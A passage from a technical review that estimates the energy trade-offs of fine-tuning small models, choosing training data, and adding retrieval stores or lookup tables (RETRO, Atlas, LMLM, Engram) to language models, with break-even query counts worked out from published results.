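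The table is probably also wrong to list 2,000 test questions for MedMCQA. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so the published errors of about 0.77 points fit roughly 4,200 questions. The researchers probably tested on MedMCQA's validation set, which has 4,183 questions. That would bring the total to 7,045.

| Questions per pass | Basis | Break-even count |
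|---|---|---|
| 3,773 | the appendix's text | 177,000 |
| 4,862 | the appendix's table | 229,000 |
| 7,045 | the published standard errors | 331,000 |

The last row is the most likely. At 1,000 questions a day, it would take about 11 months to save as much energy as the training used. Merging the adapters could shorten this. If the tuned model then used 0.040 kWh per pass, as it did before training, it would save that much energy after 29 passes, or about 204,000 questions.

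The two models have nearly equal average accuracy because the average weights nine tests equally, and six of them are MMLU subjects. The tuned 4-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the untuned 14-billion-parameter one on MMLU and PubMedQA, but trailed it by 8 points on MedQA and 6 on MedMCQA. If all 7,045 questions are weighted equally, the smaller model scores about 65% and the larger one about 70%. For a hospital with questions like those in MedQA, the smaller model would be cheaper but less accurate.

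### General models on narrow tasks

Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) compared task-specific and general models more broadly in *Power Hungry Processing*. They used CodeCarbon to measure the energy use of 88 models on ten tasks, on a machine with eight A100s. For each task, they tested eight of the most downloaded specialised models. They also tested eight general models, with 222 million to 11 billion parameters, on three of the tasks. Each model processed 1,000 queries per dataset, one at a time, and they repeated every test ten times.

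The gap was widest for tasks with a short, fixed set of answers. A BERT model fine-tuned to classify sentiment emitted 0.32 g of carbon dioxide equivalent per 1,000 queries. Flan-T5-XL, a general model with 2.8 billion parameters, emitted 2.66 g, and the 7-billion-parameter BLOOMz emitted 4.67 g, about 15 times as much as BERT. For questions about a science passage, the most efficient specialised models emitted about 0.3 g and the general models about 10 g. The gap was smaller for summaries because both kinds of model have to generate text. The specialised models emitted 4–10 g and the general models 20–30 g.

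The energy use in these examples differs by a factor of about 2 to 33, less than the several orders of magnitude that Luccioni and colleagues describe. Their general models were more accurate on average at classifying text, so part of the extra energy went toward better accuracy. Processing one query at a time and counting the idle power of the other seven GPUs both raised the measured energy. A busy server would use less energy per query with either kind of model.

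These figures give a rough estimate of how many queries it would take for fine-tuning BERT to save energy overall. The paper's energy and emissions tables imply emissions of about 140 g per kWh, although its text gives 297.6 g for the local grid. At 140 g, BLOOMz used about 0.031 Wh more per sentiment query than the BERT model. Fine-tuning BERT on SST-2 took 0.081 kWh in Pittsburgh, so the saving would offset it after about 2,600 queries, or about 63,000 with 24 trial runs. These counts combine measurements from different machines, but a website with many reviews would exceed both.

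Luccioni and colleagues also calculate "cost parity", the number of queries at which a model has used as much energy answering them as it used in training. For BLOOMz-7B, this is 593 million queries, including pre-training in the training energy. Unlike the break-even count, parity doesn't compare two models, so it can't show whether the training saved anything.

### Small tuned models in later studies

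Micallef and Borg (2025), in *MELABenchv1*, applied the T-Few accounting to Maltese, which makes up little of most models' training data. They tested 55 general models with up to 15 billion parameters on 11 tasks, and fine-tuned three small models for the tasks that had training data. On those tasks, the general models did worse than the tuned ones when given no examples in their prompts, except on sentiment analysis, where some general models beat one of the three tuned models.

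Their operation counts give the following break-even counts against two of the best general models, Aya-101 (13 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion).

| Tuned model | Parameters | Training operations | Operations per query | Queries to match Aya-101 | Queries to match Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTu | 126 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 2,700 | 300 |
| mBERT | 179 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 4.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4,300 | 490 |
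| mT5-Small | 300 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ | 7.1 × 10⁹ | 1,200 | 140 |

Llama 3 needed nearly nine times as many operations per query as Aya-101 despite having fewer parameters, probably because it accepts longer inputs and so processed more of the long European Union documents in the tests. The counts are averages, and the two BERT models did only the classification tasks, so the count for a particular task could be very different. Still, even a few thousand queries is a low threshold. Two of the 11 tasks had no training data, so fine-tuning wasn't an option for them.

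Some tasks don't need a language model. Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, sorted public comments on where Germany should store its nuclear waste into 14 topics. They trained simple statistical classifiers on 189 comments and tested them on another 189, repeating this for ten random splits. They gave the language models no examples. The language models used much more energy but were no more accurate than the simple classifiers, and sometimes less. Depending on the model and hardware, a test used from less than a milliwatt-hour to more than a kilowatt-hour. Zschache and Hartwig didn't count the energy for training the classifiers, and a few examples in the prompt might have helped the language models.

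Small models fall behind on harder tasks. Garg, Gaba and colleagues (2026), in *Emissions and Performance Trade-off Between Small and Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models with up to 250 million parameters for six tasks. By their count, the small models did about as well as large ones on four: judging sentiment, writing stories, summarising code and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On the last of these, the best small model scored 88% and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 80%. The small models did worse on the other two tasks, programming and step-by-step reasoning. R1 solved 65.9% of the programming problems, while the best small model solved 12.8%.

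Their emissions comparison is unreliable. They report reductions of up to 13,000-fold, but they didn't measure the large models' emissions. They scaled an estimate of 4.32 g per GPT-3 query by the number of active parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this gives 0.0018 g per token. At the American average of 350 g per kWh, that is about 18 joules per token, 27 times the figure for a model of that size in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*. The figures for the small models also look doubtful, because two models of similar size (66 and 82 million parameters) are reported to differ 87-fold in emissions on the same task.

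Fine-tuning can also help models between these extremes. In *CEGI*, Kumar, Pathak and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for tasks such as summarising conversations and writing database queries. They conclude that the smaller tuned models perform comparably to large ones with much lower emissions. Their index combines emissions, improvement and the number of trained parameters but not the number of queries, so a user would still have to work out how many queries it takes to offset the emissions from training.

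### Choosing the training examples

Using less training data lowers the break-even count. If a twentieth of the data were enough, the 2 kWh run in the earlier example would take about 0.1 kWh, and the count would fall from 50,000 queries to 2,500. But some methods for choosing the examples take more computation than they save.

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, counted both the choosing and the training. They started with about 96 million tokens of general instructions and answers, and looked for the examples most useful for a particular test. They compared random choice with four methods:

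- BM25 looks for examples that share words with sample questions from the test.
- Embed uses a 220-million-parameter model to turn texts into vectors and picks the examples closest to the sample questions.
- PPL has a language model read every example and ranks them by perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text.
- LESS works out how training on each example would change the weights, and picks those whose changes would also help with the sample questions.

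PPL and LESS used a 7-billion-parameter model for the selection. The last two columns below compare each method's operations with one training pass over all the data.

| Method | Operations for choosing | Share of a full pass, 7-billion model | Share of a full pass, 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 10⁸ | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Embed | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1% | 0.1% |
| PPL | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 34% | 3% |
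| LESS | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 184% | 17% |

For a 7-billion-parameter model, choosing training examples with LESS takes nearly twice as much computation as training once on the full dataset. LESS first trains the model briefly on 5% of the data and then computes a gradient for every example. Yin and Rush cite 54 hours on one A100 for this. At 400 W, that is about 22 kWh, eight times the energy used by the largest medical training run.

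Yin and Rush then trained more than 600 models to see whether better data selection justified the computation it required. For a fixed amount of training data, LESS gave the best results. For a fixed amount of total computation, BM25 and Embed were better with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. PPL and LESS were better only with the 70-billion-parameter model, where training takes so much computation that selection adds little to the total. They estimate that the trained model should be at least 5 times as large as the selecting model for PPL, and 10 times for LESS. These ratios are approximate because they were extrapolated from results at 7 and 13 billion parameters.

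All these results are for a single pass over the data. Developers often train for several passes, which increases the computation needed for training but not for selection, so PPL and LESS might do better than these results suggest. The best amount of data also depends on how much computation is available. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) describes a method that chooses the number of examples and the examples themselves together, for a fixed amount of computation.

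An organisation with many tasks can spread the compute for data selection across them by using LESS, which can reuse most of its gradient calculations when it chooses examples from the same collection for a different task. When Yin and Rush tested a 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU, LESS matched the best methods that needed less compute once they divided its selection compute among 10 tasks, and beat them at 20. An organisation with only one or two tasks would do better to start with BM25, which needs no GPU and, in their experience, only about 50 sample questions.

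## Moving facts out of pre-training: RETRO to Engram

The break-even counts in the previous section apply to models that are already pre-trained. A developer who hasn't trained a model yet could also use a knowledge base to save energy in pre-training, by giving the model fewer parameters or training it on fewer tokens.

Moving facts into a separate store could let a model use fewer parameters, because the number of parameters limits how much a network can hold. At about 2 bits per parameter, the estimate used earlier for LoRA adapters, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold at most 1.75 GB. Holding more facts takes more parameters, and an ordinary model uses all of them to process every token. A store can grow without this extra computation if each query uses only a few entries. A store could also reduce training because it needs only one copy of each fact, whereas research cited in *Co-LMLM*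 (2026) found that a model recalls a fact better the more often its training text repeats it.

### RETRO and its trillion-token store

Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, tested the idea at DeepMind with a design called RETRO. It works as follows:

1. The developers cut the store's text into chunks of 64 tokens. A frozen BERT model turns each chunk into a vector, which serves as its search key. Each entry holds the chunk and the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document.
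2. RETRO cuts the text it is processing into 64-token chunks too. For each one, a search program finds the "nearest neighbours", the entries with the most similar keys. The developers used two neighbours per chunk in training.
3. A small two-layer network, the encoder, reads the neighbours and turns them into vectors.
4. In every third layer of the main network, starting from the sixth, the tokens of the next chunk attend to those vectors. This step is called chunked cross-attention.

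The model can't use a chunk's neighbours while predicting that chunk, because the search needs the finished chunk and its results would give away the answer. BERT stays frozen, so the developers could find the neighbours for all the training text in advance. Searching during training would have been too slow.

Processing the neighbours takes little computation. With two neighbours of 128 tokens each, the encoder processes four retrieved tokens for every token of text, but it has only about 19 million parameters, so it adds about 1% to the computation of the 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO. With 40 neighbours, the most that still helped the largest model, the encoder would add about 20%. Cross-attention adds further computation in both cases.

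With a store of 1.75 trillion tokens, the 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO predicted text better than Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion) on most parts of the Pile, a varied collection of texts. The well-known claim that RETRO matches models 25 times its size comes from this result. But Jurassic-1 and Gopher were trained on different data from RETRO, so the comparison with Borgeaud and colleagues' own models is more informative. In that comparison, on some datasets, adding the store helped about as much as making the model ten times larger. The store didn't help with mathematics problems or technical chat logs, probably because the search found nothing useful.

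Copying explains some, but not all, of RETRO's improvement. On a set of Wikipedia articles, a plain model had a perplexity of 22.96. After it was converted to RETRO, its perplexity fell to 18.97 with Wikipedia as the store and to 3.92 with the full store, which contained passages that overlapped with the test articles. Borgeaud and colleagues therefore repeated some of their tests on chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the training text, and RETRO still did better than the plain models.

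A finished model can also be converted to RETRO by freezing its original weights and training only the encoder and the cross-attention. In the experiments, this took 6 million sequences, 3% of the number used in pre-training, and the results came close to those of a RETRO trained from scratch. At 2,048 tokens per sequence, that is about 12 billion tokens. For the largest model, the 6ND rule gives at most 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1,000 GPU-hours on A100s at the speed in the European Commission's example.

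The full index took up 93 TB, probably most of it keys. If each of the 28 billion keys consisted of 768 four-byte numbers, the usual size for BERT, the keys took about 86 TB and the text about 7 TB. One search took 10 ms and served a whole chunk. Borgeaud and colleagues call the added computation and time negligible compared with generating the tokens. This comparison leaves out the electricity used to keep 93 TB available.

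RETRO saves training computation only if the developer uses its better accuracy to train a smaller model or stop earlier. With the same model size and training text, it needs more computation than an ordinary model. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) compares pairs of ordinary and RETRO models, each trained on 330 billion tokens, and lists RETRO's extra computation at each size.

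### Small models with a store and large ones without

In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) asked whether a datastore is a better use of training computation than a larger model or more text. They gave ordinary language models three retrieved passages in the prompt, drawn from a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens, 83% of which came from general web pages.

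Pre-training a new model for every combination would have been too expensive, so the researchers used models with 1 to 12 billion parameters from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers had saved copies at many points in training. To vary the size of the store, they indexed it once, fetched the 1,000 closest passages for each question, and then dropped passages at random. If each passage has a 10% chance of staying, the best three that remain are almost always the same three that a search of a random tenth of the store would return.

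The gains depended heavily on the task. These are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, in per cent:

| Test | No store | Wikipedia only | Full store |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions (search-engine questions) | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU (general exams) | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

On the first two tests, this model with a store of under 100 billion tokens beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 without one. On the two exam tests, no smaller model with a store beat a larger one without. Pythia models stayed close to guessing on both exams, even with 12 billion parameters and the full store, because a weak model can't reason with the facts a store supplies.

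The table also shows that a much smaller store can be enough. Wikipedia alone, with a few billion tokens, gave the same score on Natural Questions as the full store, though that test favours Wikipedia because its answers come from a 2018 copy of the site. On the exams, the rest of the store added only about 1 point.

Shao and colleagues calculated training computation as 6ND for pre-training and 2ND for building the index, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For the index, N is the size of the retriever, the network that turns passages into vectors. The retriever had 177 million parameters and read each passage once, so indexing a token took about a hundredth as many operations as training a 7-billion-parameter model on it.

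With a store of 100 billion tokens, the smallest Pythia model, at 1 billion parameters, matched the 12-billion-parameter version on both trivia and search-engine questions. By these rules, pre-training on 300 billion tokens took 2.2 × 10²² operations for the large model and 1.8 × 10²¹ for the small one. Indexing the store added 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations to the small model's total, about 2%. The small model and its store therefore needed about a twelfth of the computation used to train the large model.

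Shao and colleagues left the search and the longer prompts out of this comparison. Three retrieved passages of up to 256 words each add about 1,000 tokens to a prompt. With those tokens included, the 1-billion-parameter model needs fewer operations per query than the 12-billion-parameter one only if the rest of the prompt and the answer total more than about 90 tokens. Their prompts were probably well over that, because each contained five worked examples.

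Searching a larger store takes more computation even if the model stays small, and this raises the threshold. The researchers used a flat index, which compares the question with every stored passage. At about 340 tokens per passage and 768 numbers per vector, searching 100 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹¹ operations and raises the threshold to about 110 tokens. Searching all 1.4 trillion takes about 6.5 × 10¹² operations, three times as many as the small model needs to read the retrieved passages, and raises the threshold to about 390. Other kinds of index avoid most of the comparisons but take more work to build.

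### How large the store should be

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained their own models from scratch, so they could control which text each model had seen. The models had 30 million to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The store came either from text held back from training or from the training text itself. They fitted this formula to the results:

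L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × (N/10⁹)^−δ × (D/10N)^−ζ × log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

L measures how badly the model predicts the correct answer. P is the value of L without a store, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of stored tokens. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each of nine tests. Because of the logarithm, each further addition to the store helps less. When δ and ζ are positive, as they are on seven of the nine tests, retrieval helps most if the model is small and has had little training for its size.

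In the measurements, a store with one token per model parameter gave a median of 91% of the largest gain. At that ratio, a 1-billion-parameter model would need only about a billion tokens, far fewer than the earlier studies used. Shao and colleagues saw no clear levelling off in how well their models predicted text as the store grew, but their store had many overlapping passages, and a larger store contains more of them.

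The energy used for indexing depends on the retriever. Singh and colleagues used one with 8 billion parameters, which takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations to index a token. Training on a token takes fewer operations than that for any model with fewer than about 2.7 billion parameters, which includes all but the largest model in the study. Indexing and pre-training on the same number of tokens therefore don't take the same amount of computation. But if the store has only one token per parameter of the model being trained, and that model trains on 100 billion tokens, indexing takes just 2.7% as many operations as pre-training.

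It's less clear that a store lets a developer cut pre-training. The formula describes how much probability a model gives the correct answer. When Singh and colleagues measured whether models chose that answer over the others on multiple-choice tests, the pattern reversed, and larger models with more training gained more from retrieval. A developer who cuts pre-training and relies on retrieval instead could end up with a model that is less able to use the retrieved text.

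Stores built from text that the model had already trained on provided 72–92% of the gain provided by stores built from new text. The models had evidently not retained much of their training text, which supports the view that pre-training is an inefficient way to store facts. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on removing anything from the training data.

### Leaving looked-up facts out of the loss

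RETRO still trains the network to predict every token, including names and dates that it could look up. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* and called the resulting models LMLMs.

Training first required text with the lookups marked. GPT-4o annotated 1,000 documents, and a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 learned to filter out poor annotations. Another version, trained on the cleaned examples, then annotated about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million triples, such as "Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769".

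In the annotated text, a lookup comes just before the fact. The model learns to write the query "Napoleon, birth date", the database's answer follows, and the sentence then continues with the date. The training loss is

loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

where the sum leaves out the tokens of the database's answer. The model gets no credit for guessing the answer, so it has little reason to memorise it. It still learns to write the query and to use the result. When it runs, a special token triggers a search for the closest matching entry.

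Leaving tokens out of the loss saves almost no computation by itself. The answers still pass through the network, because later tokens attend to them, and the queries make the text longer. Any saving has to come from a smaller model or faster learning. Zhao and colleagues did find that models trained this way had lower perplexity than ordinary models after the same number of training steps.

The largest model had 382 million parameters. When it wrote short biographies, a checker found support for 31.9% of its statements, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 34.0% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The score fell to 12.8% with the database switched off, so the facts came from outside the weights.

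On five general language tests, it averaged 37.8%, about the same as the ordinary model of its size, while guessing would score 30.7%, so it isn't a substitute for a model 18 times larger. In the biography test, the researchers raised the probability of the tokens that start a lookup, so the results don't show how reliably the model would start lookups when needed without that help.

A simpler method did better on one test. Zhao and colleagues gave four Wikipedia passages to an older GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters and no special pre-training. It completed 75.8% of short factual statements correctly, compared with 58.7% for an LMLM of the same size. The LMLM did better on biographies, scoring 23.9% against GPT-2's 20.1%.

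Training took up to 8 days on one H100, or 192 GPU-hours, which doesn't include annotating the text. The annotator had to read all 3 billion tokens and write them out again with the lookups added. By the 2ND rule, that takes at least 9.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Pre-training the 382-million-parameter model on about 27.5 billion tokens took 6.3 × 10¹⁹, so annotation probably needed about 1.5 times as much computation as training. Generating text also uses GPUs less efficiently than training does. Developers could share the annotated text or use it to train larger models, where annotation would be a smaller share of the total computation.

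The database has a clearer advantage when facts change. In a test with invented authors, researchers made a model forget some of these authors by deleting their database entries, with no further training and no loss of general ability. *Co-LMLM* keeps the idea but replaces the triples with an index that has no fixed format. The model learns during pre-training to search this index with vectors instead of written queries.

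### Engram, a lookup table inside the network

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University that puts the store inside the model. The store is a very large table of trained vectors rather than documents or written facts.

For each token, Engram does the following:

1. It replaces the token and the ones just before it with standard forms, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same token.
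2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. Such short runs are called n-grams.
3. Eight hash functions turn each n-gram into eight row numbers. A hash function is a fixed calculation that always gives the same number for the same input. There are far more possible n-grams than rows, so some have to share a row, but two n-grams are unlikely to share all eight.
4. The model fetches the 16 rows and joins them into one vector, e.
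5. It multiplies e by two learned matrices to get a key k and a value v, and compares the key with h, the network's current vector for the token.

The comparison produces a gate, a number between 0 and 1:

α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h and k are rescaled to a standard size, d is the number of entries in each, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The model mixes α × v with information from nearby tokens, then adds the result to its calculation. If the stored vector doesn't suit the context, α can fall close to 0, so that little of the vector is added. In the main experiment, the model adds stored vectors at layers 2 and 15 of 30.

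The number of rows fetched doesn't depend on the size of the table, so a larger table adds parameters without adding operations. Mixture-of-experts models also leave most of their weights unused for each token, but they have to calculate which experts to use. Engram needs only the text, so it can find the row numbers before the network starts.

Cheng and colleagues compared a mixture-of-experts model with a version that had the same total parameters, used the same number per token and trained on the same text. To make the second model, they removed 17 of the 72 experts from each layer and used the freed parameters for the table. A third model had a larger table. All three trained on 262 billion tokens.

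| | Experts only | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 3.8 billion | 3.8 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Parameters in the table | none | 5.7 billion | 18.5 billion |
| MMLU (%) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH, reasoning (%) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| TriviaQA (%) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA, facts (%) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
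| HumanEval, programming (%) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Engram-27B gained more on reasoning than on plain factual questions, even though it was designed to store knowledge. Cheng and colleagues explain that an ordinary model uses its first several layers to work out that a phrase such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to one person. In Engram-27B, the table does part of this, so the vectors at layer 5 most resembled those at about layer 12 of the experts-only model, and more of the network was free for harder work.

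Switching off the table in the finished model cut its TriviaQA score to 29% of normal, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81–93% of normal. Together with the small gains on factual questions, this suggests that the table mostly holds facts that the experts would otherwise have stored.

At a fixed total size, enlarging the table helps only up to a point, because a table can't replace calculation that depends on context. In smaller experiments, the best results came from giving the table 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token and giving the rest to experts.

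### What equal FLOPs leave out

Equal-FLOP results show better accuracy for the same computation. To estimate a saving, we need to know how much computation gives the same accuracy. Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence on this. Engram-27B reached the experts-only model's final loss after about 46,000 of 50,000 training steps, using about 8% less computation. The figure is approximate because they rounded the losses to two decimals.

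The Engram paper also emphasises a larger saving, of 18%, on long-text tasks. After 41,000 steps, or 82% of the pre-training computation, Engram-27B roughly matched the fully trained baseline at predicting long texts and beat it on six of eight kinds of long-text test. But its pre-training loss was still worse, at 1.66 against 1.63, so 8% is a better estimate of the saving for general use.

An 8% saving in operations doesn't guarantee an 8% saving in energy. During training, the table is spread over many GPUs, which must exchange rows in the forward pass and gradients in the backward pass. In the BERT measurements, this kind of communication could increase energy use severalfold. The table also needs memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the common figure for full training, the extra 12.8 billion parameters in Engram-40B take up about 205 GB, the capacity of about two and a half 80 GB GPUs.

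*The COUNT* (2026) describes a way around this problem. Its table records how often n-grams occur in the training text. These counts don't change during training, so they can stay in the computer's ordinary memory. The table took up as much as 797 GB of that memory without increasing the computation. Swapping in counts from mathematics, biomedicine or law after training improved results in those fields without any fine-tuning.

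Running a finished Engram model is easier because the table no longer changes. Cheng and colleagues kept a 100-billion-parameter table in ordinary memory and fetched rows while the GPU was working on the first layer. An 8-billion-parameter model generated 2.8% fewer tokens per second, and a 4-billion-parameter model generated 1.9% fewer. This test measured only speed, and the largest table they trained to measure accuracy had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

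The extra memory also uses power. If a server draws 1,000 W, adding memory that draws 40 W and reduces speed by 2.8% raises the energy per token by about 7%. CodeCarbon might not show the increase in power, because it can assign the same power to very different amounts of memory.

Other developers are working on the same design. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) tests n-gram tables with Engram's gate and describes the extra computation per token as negligible. *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) reports that adding more hash functions brings only modest improvements. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) reuses one model's frozen table in a second model. This could spread the energy for training a table over several models, but one variant made the second model worse.

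### One pre-training run and many copies of the store

A document store has a different problem, because the developer saves the training energy but every operator has to run the store. In the Pythia example, the small model and its index needed about 2.0 × 10²² fewer training operations than the large model. At 10¹⁴ operations per second and 300 W, the values used earlier for an 8-billion-parameter model, this saves about 16,500 kWh.

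At four bytes per number, the vectors for 100 billion tokens take up about 0.9 TB. Suppose a server that holds them draws 200 W continuously, or 4.8 kWh a day. It could run for more than nine years before using as much energy as was saved in training. If 100 organisations each ran such a server, together they would use that much in about 34 days.

The smaller model also uses less energy per query. With 500 tokens of prompt and answer besides the passages, it needs about 8.6 × 10¹² fewer operations than the larger model, even counting the search. At the same speed and power, that saves 0.007 Wh per query, so an operator needs about 670,000 queries a day for the savings to cover the server's electricity. Operators with fewer queries could share a server or keep a smaller store. Wikipedia alone would be enough for questions like those in Natural Questions.

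## Retrieval in place of task training: Atlas and later comparisons

RETRO and Engram change how a developer pre-trains a model. Most organisations start from a model that is already trained, and a searchable corpus could reduce the fine-tuning needed to fit it to their task. A task usually involves facts, such as what a warning light in a particular car means, and a way of answering, such as giving a short phrase instead of a paragraph. A corpus can supply the facts, so the amount of fine-tuning still needed depends on how much the task requires beyond them.

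### Atlas: 64 examples and a search index

Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, trained a search program and a language model together. Their system, developed at Meta, answers a question in three steps:

1. The retriever, a network the size of BERT, turns the question into a vector and finds the passages with the most similar stored vectors.
2. The first half of the language model, a version of Google's T5, reads each passage separately, together with the question.
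3. The second half attends to all the passages at once and writes the answer.

Nobody has to label which passages are useful. For each retrieved passage k, the language model gives the correct answer some probability p_k after reading the question and that passage alone. The retriever has its own similarity score for the passage, s_k. Training moves the retriever's shares towards the language model's:

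exp(s_k/θ) ÷ Σ exp(s_j/θ) → p_k ÷ Σ p_j

The constant θ sets how strongly the top passages outweigh the others. The retriever learns to prefer passages that make the right answer more likely.

After fine-tuning on 64 examples from Natural Questions, the 11-billion-parameter Atlas answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 64 examples in its prompt, answered 39.6%. The choice of corpus changed Atlas's score by more than this 2.8-point gap. With only Wikipedia in the index, Atlas scored 45.1% using a copy from December 2018, close to when the questions were collected, and 41.3% using one from December 2021.

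Fine-tuning consisted of 30 steps of 32 examples, with 40 passages per example. If every passage filled the 384-token limit, the model processed about 15 million tokens, which took about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. At the speed in the European Commission's example, that would take 1.2 GPU-hours on an A100 and use about 0.5 kWh at 400 W.

Atlas saves much less computation per query than its size suggests. Reading 40 full passages takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations, as many as PaLM needs to process about 156 tokens. PaLM's 64 examples are longer than that, but a server could cache them, leaving PaLM to process only a short question and its answer. Atlas could then need more operations per query than PaLM, which is 50 times larger.

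### Learning to use passages

Retrieval helped little until the language model had learned to use it. Izacard and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter version of Atlas on 64 examples from Natural Questions. Without passages, it scored 6.5%. With passages only during fine-tuning, it scored 9.0%. After general pre-training with retrieval, in which it used passages to help fill in missing words, it scored 45.0%.

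Izacard and colleagues put the total computation for training the largest Atlas model at 3.5 × 10²² operations, or about 65,000 A100 hours at the Commission's speed. Nearly all of that went into the original pre-training of T5. The retrieval stage had 10,000 steps of 128 texts with 20 passages each. By the same method as before, it took at most about 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1,000 GPU-hours, including updates to the index. PaLM's pre-training took about 50 times as much computation as all of Atlas's training.

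Updating the index is necessary because training changes the retriever. The stored vectors come from an older version of it, so they gradually stop matching the vectors it produces for new questions. The program therefore has to encode the whole corpus again at intervals. Izacard and colleagues estimate the extra computation as

overhead = (N × P_R) ÷ (4 × B × K × P_L × R)

Here N is the number of passages in the index, B the batch size, K the number of passages per example and R the number of training steps between index updates. P_R and P_L are the sizes of the retriever and the language model. The factor of 4 covers the forward and backward passes and a repeated forward pass that saves memory. With 37 million Wikipedia passages, batches of 64, 20 passages per example and an index update every 1,000 steps, the overhead for the 3-billion-parameter model is about 30%. The formula counts all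 of T5's parameters for each passage, but only the encoder, about half the model, processes the passages, so the true overhead is probably closer to 60%.

For a small task, updating the index can take far more computation than fine-tuning. Encoding its 37 million passages once takes about five times as many operations as the whole 64-example fine-tuning run. With the web pages that Atlas also used, the index has 387 million passages, and one update takes about 50 times as many operations as the fine-tuning run.

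Training only the part of the retriever that encodes questions takes less compute. The part that encodes passages stays frozen, so the index of stored vectors never needs an update. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy, in per cent, on a version of Natural Questions.

| Retriever during fine-tuning | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in full, with index updates | 44.3 | 47.0 |
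| Trained in full, re-encoding only the top 100 passages | 44.2 | 47.1 |
| Question encoder only | 45.0 | 44.9 |
| Frozen | 36.8 | 38.0 |

With 64 examples, training the question encoder alone worked as well as training everything. With 1,024, it scored about 2 points lower than training everything, but still did much better than keeping the retriever frozen.

Later systems often keep this division of labour. *FedRAG* (Fajardo, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) describes software that trains either the retriever or the language model while the other stays frozen, and one of its methods trains the retriever with the same kind of signal as Atlas. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for History-Aware Dense Retriever in RAG* (2026) reports that training a 0.6-billion-parameter retriever took at most about three hours and used less than 32 GB of GPU memory, with no change to the language model. One GPU drawing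 400 W would use 1.2 kWh in three hours, about as much as the medical LoRA run for Qwen3-4B.

### What a full training set still added

Atlas worked with few examples but kept improving with more. Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned it on several tasks from KILT, a collection of tests that draw on Wikipedia, first with 64 examples and then with each task's full training set.

| Task | 64 examples (%) | Full training set (%) | Gain |
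|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a fact (T-REx) | 58.9 | 85.1 | 26.2 |
| Naming the article a phrase refers to | 66.5 | 90.6 | 24.1 |
| Natural Questions | 43.6 | 61.3 | 17.7 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 34.7 | 50.6 | 15.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.4 | 84.0 | 7.6 |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 87.1 | 93.5 | 6.4 |

With the index, a developer could train a usable model in about one GPU-hour, and it scored 42.4% on the standard version of Natural Questions. Training on the full set raised the score by 18 points, to 60.4%, but took 5,000 steps of 64 examples. By the same estimate as before, that is as much as 400 GPU-hours, not counting index updates.

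More examples may have produced these gains by teaching the expected form of an answer, improving the search, or putting some facts into the weights. On the exam questions in MMLU, where the facts matter less, task training helped more than retrieval did. Going from 5 examples per subject to 95,000 related questions raised T5 from 36.1% to 54.0% and Atlas from 43.4% to 65.8%. Retrieval added 7 points with 5 examples per subject and 12 points with the 95,000 questions.

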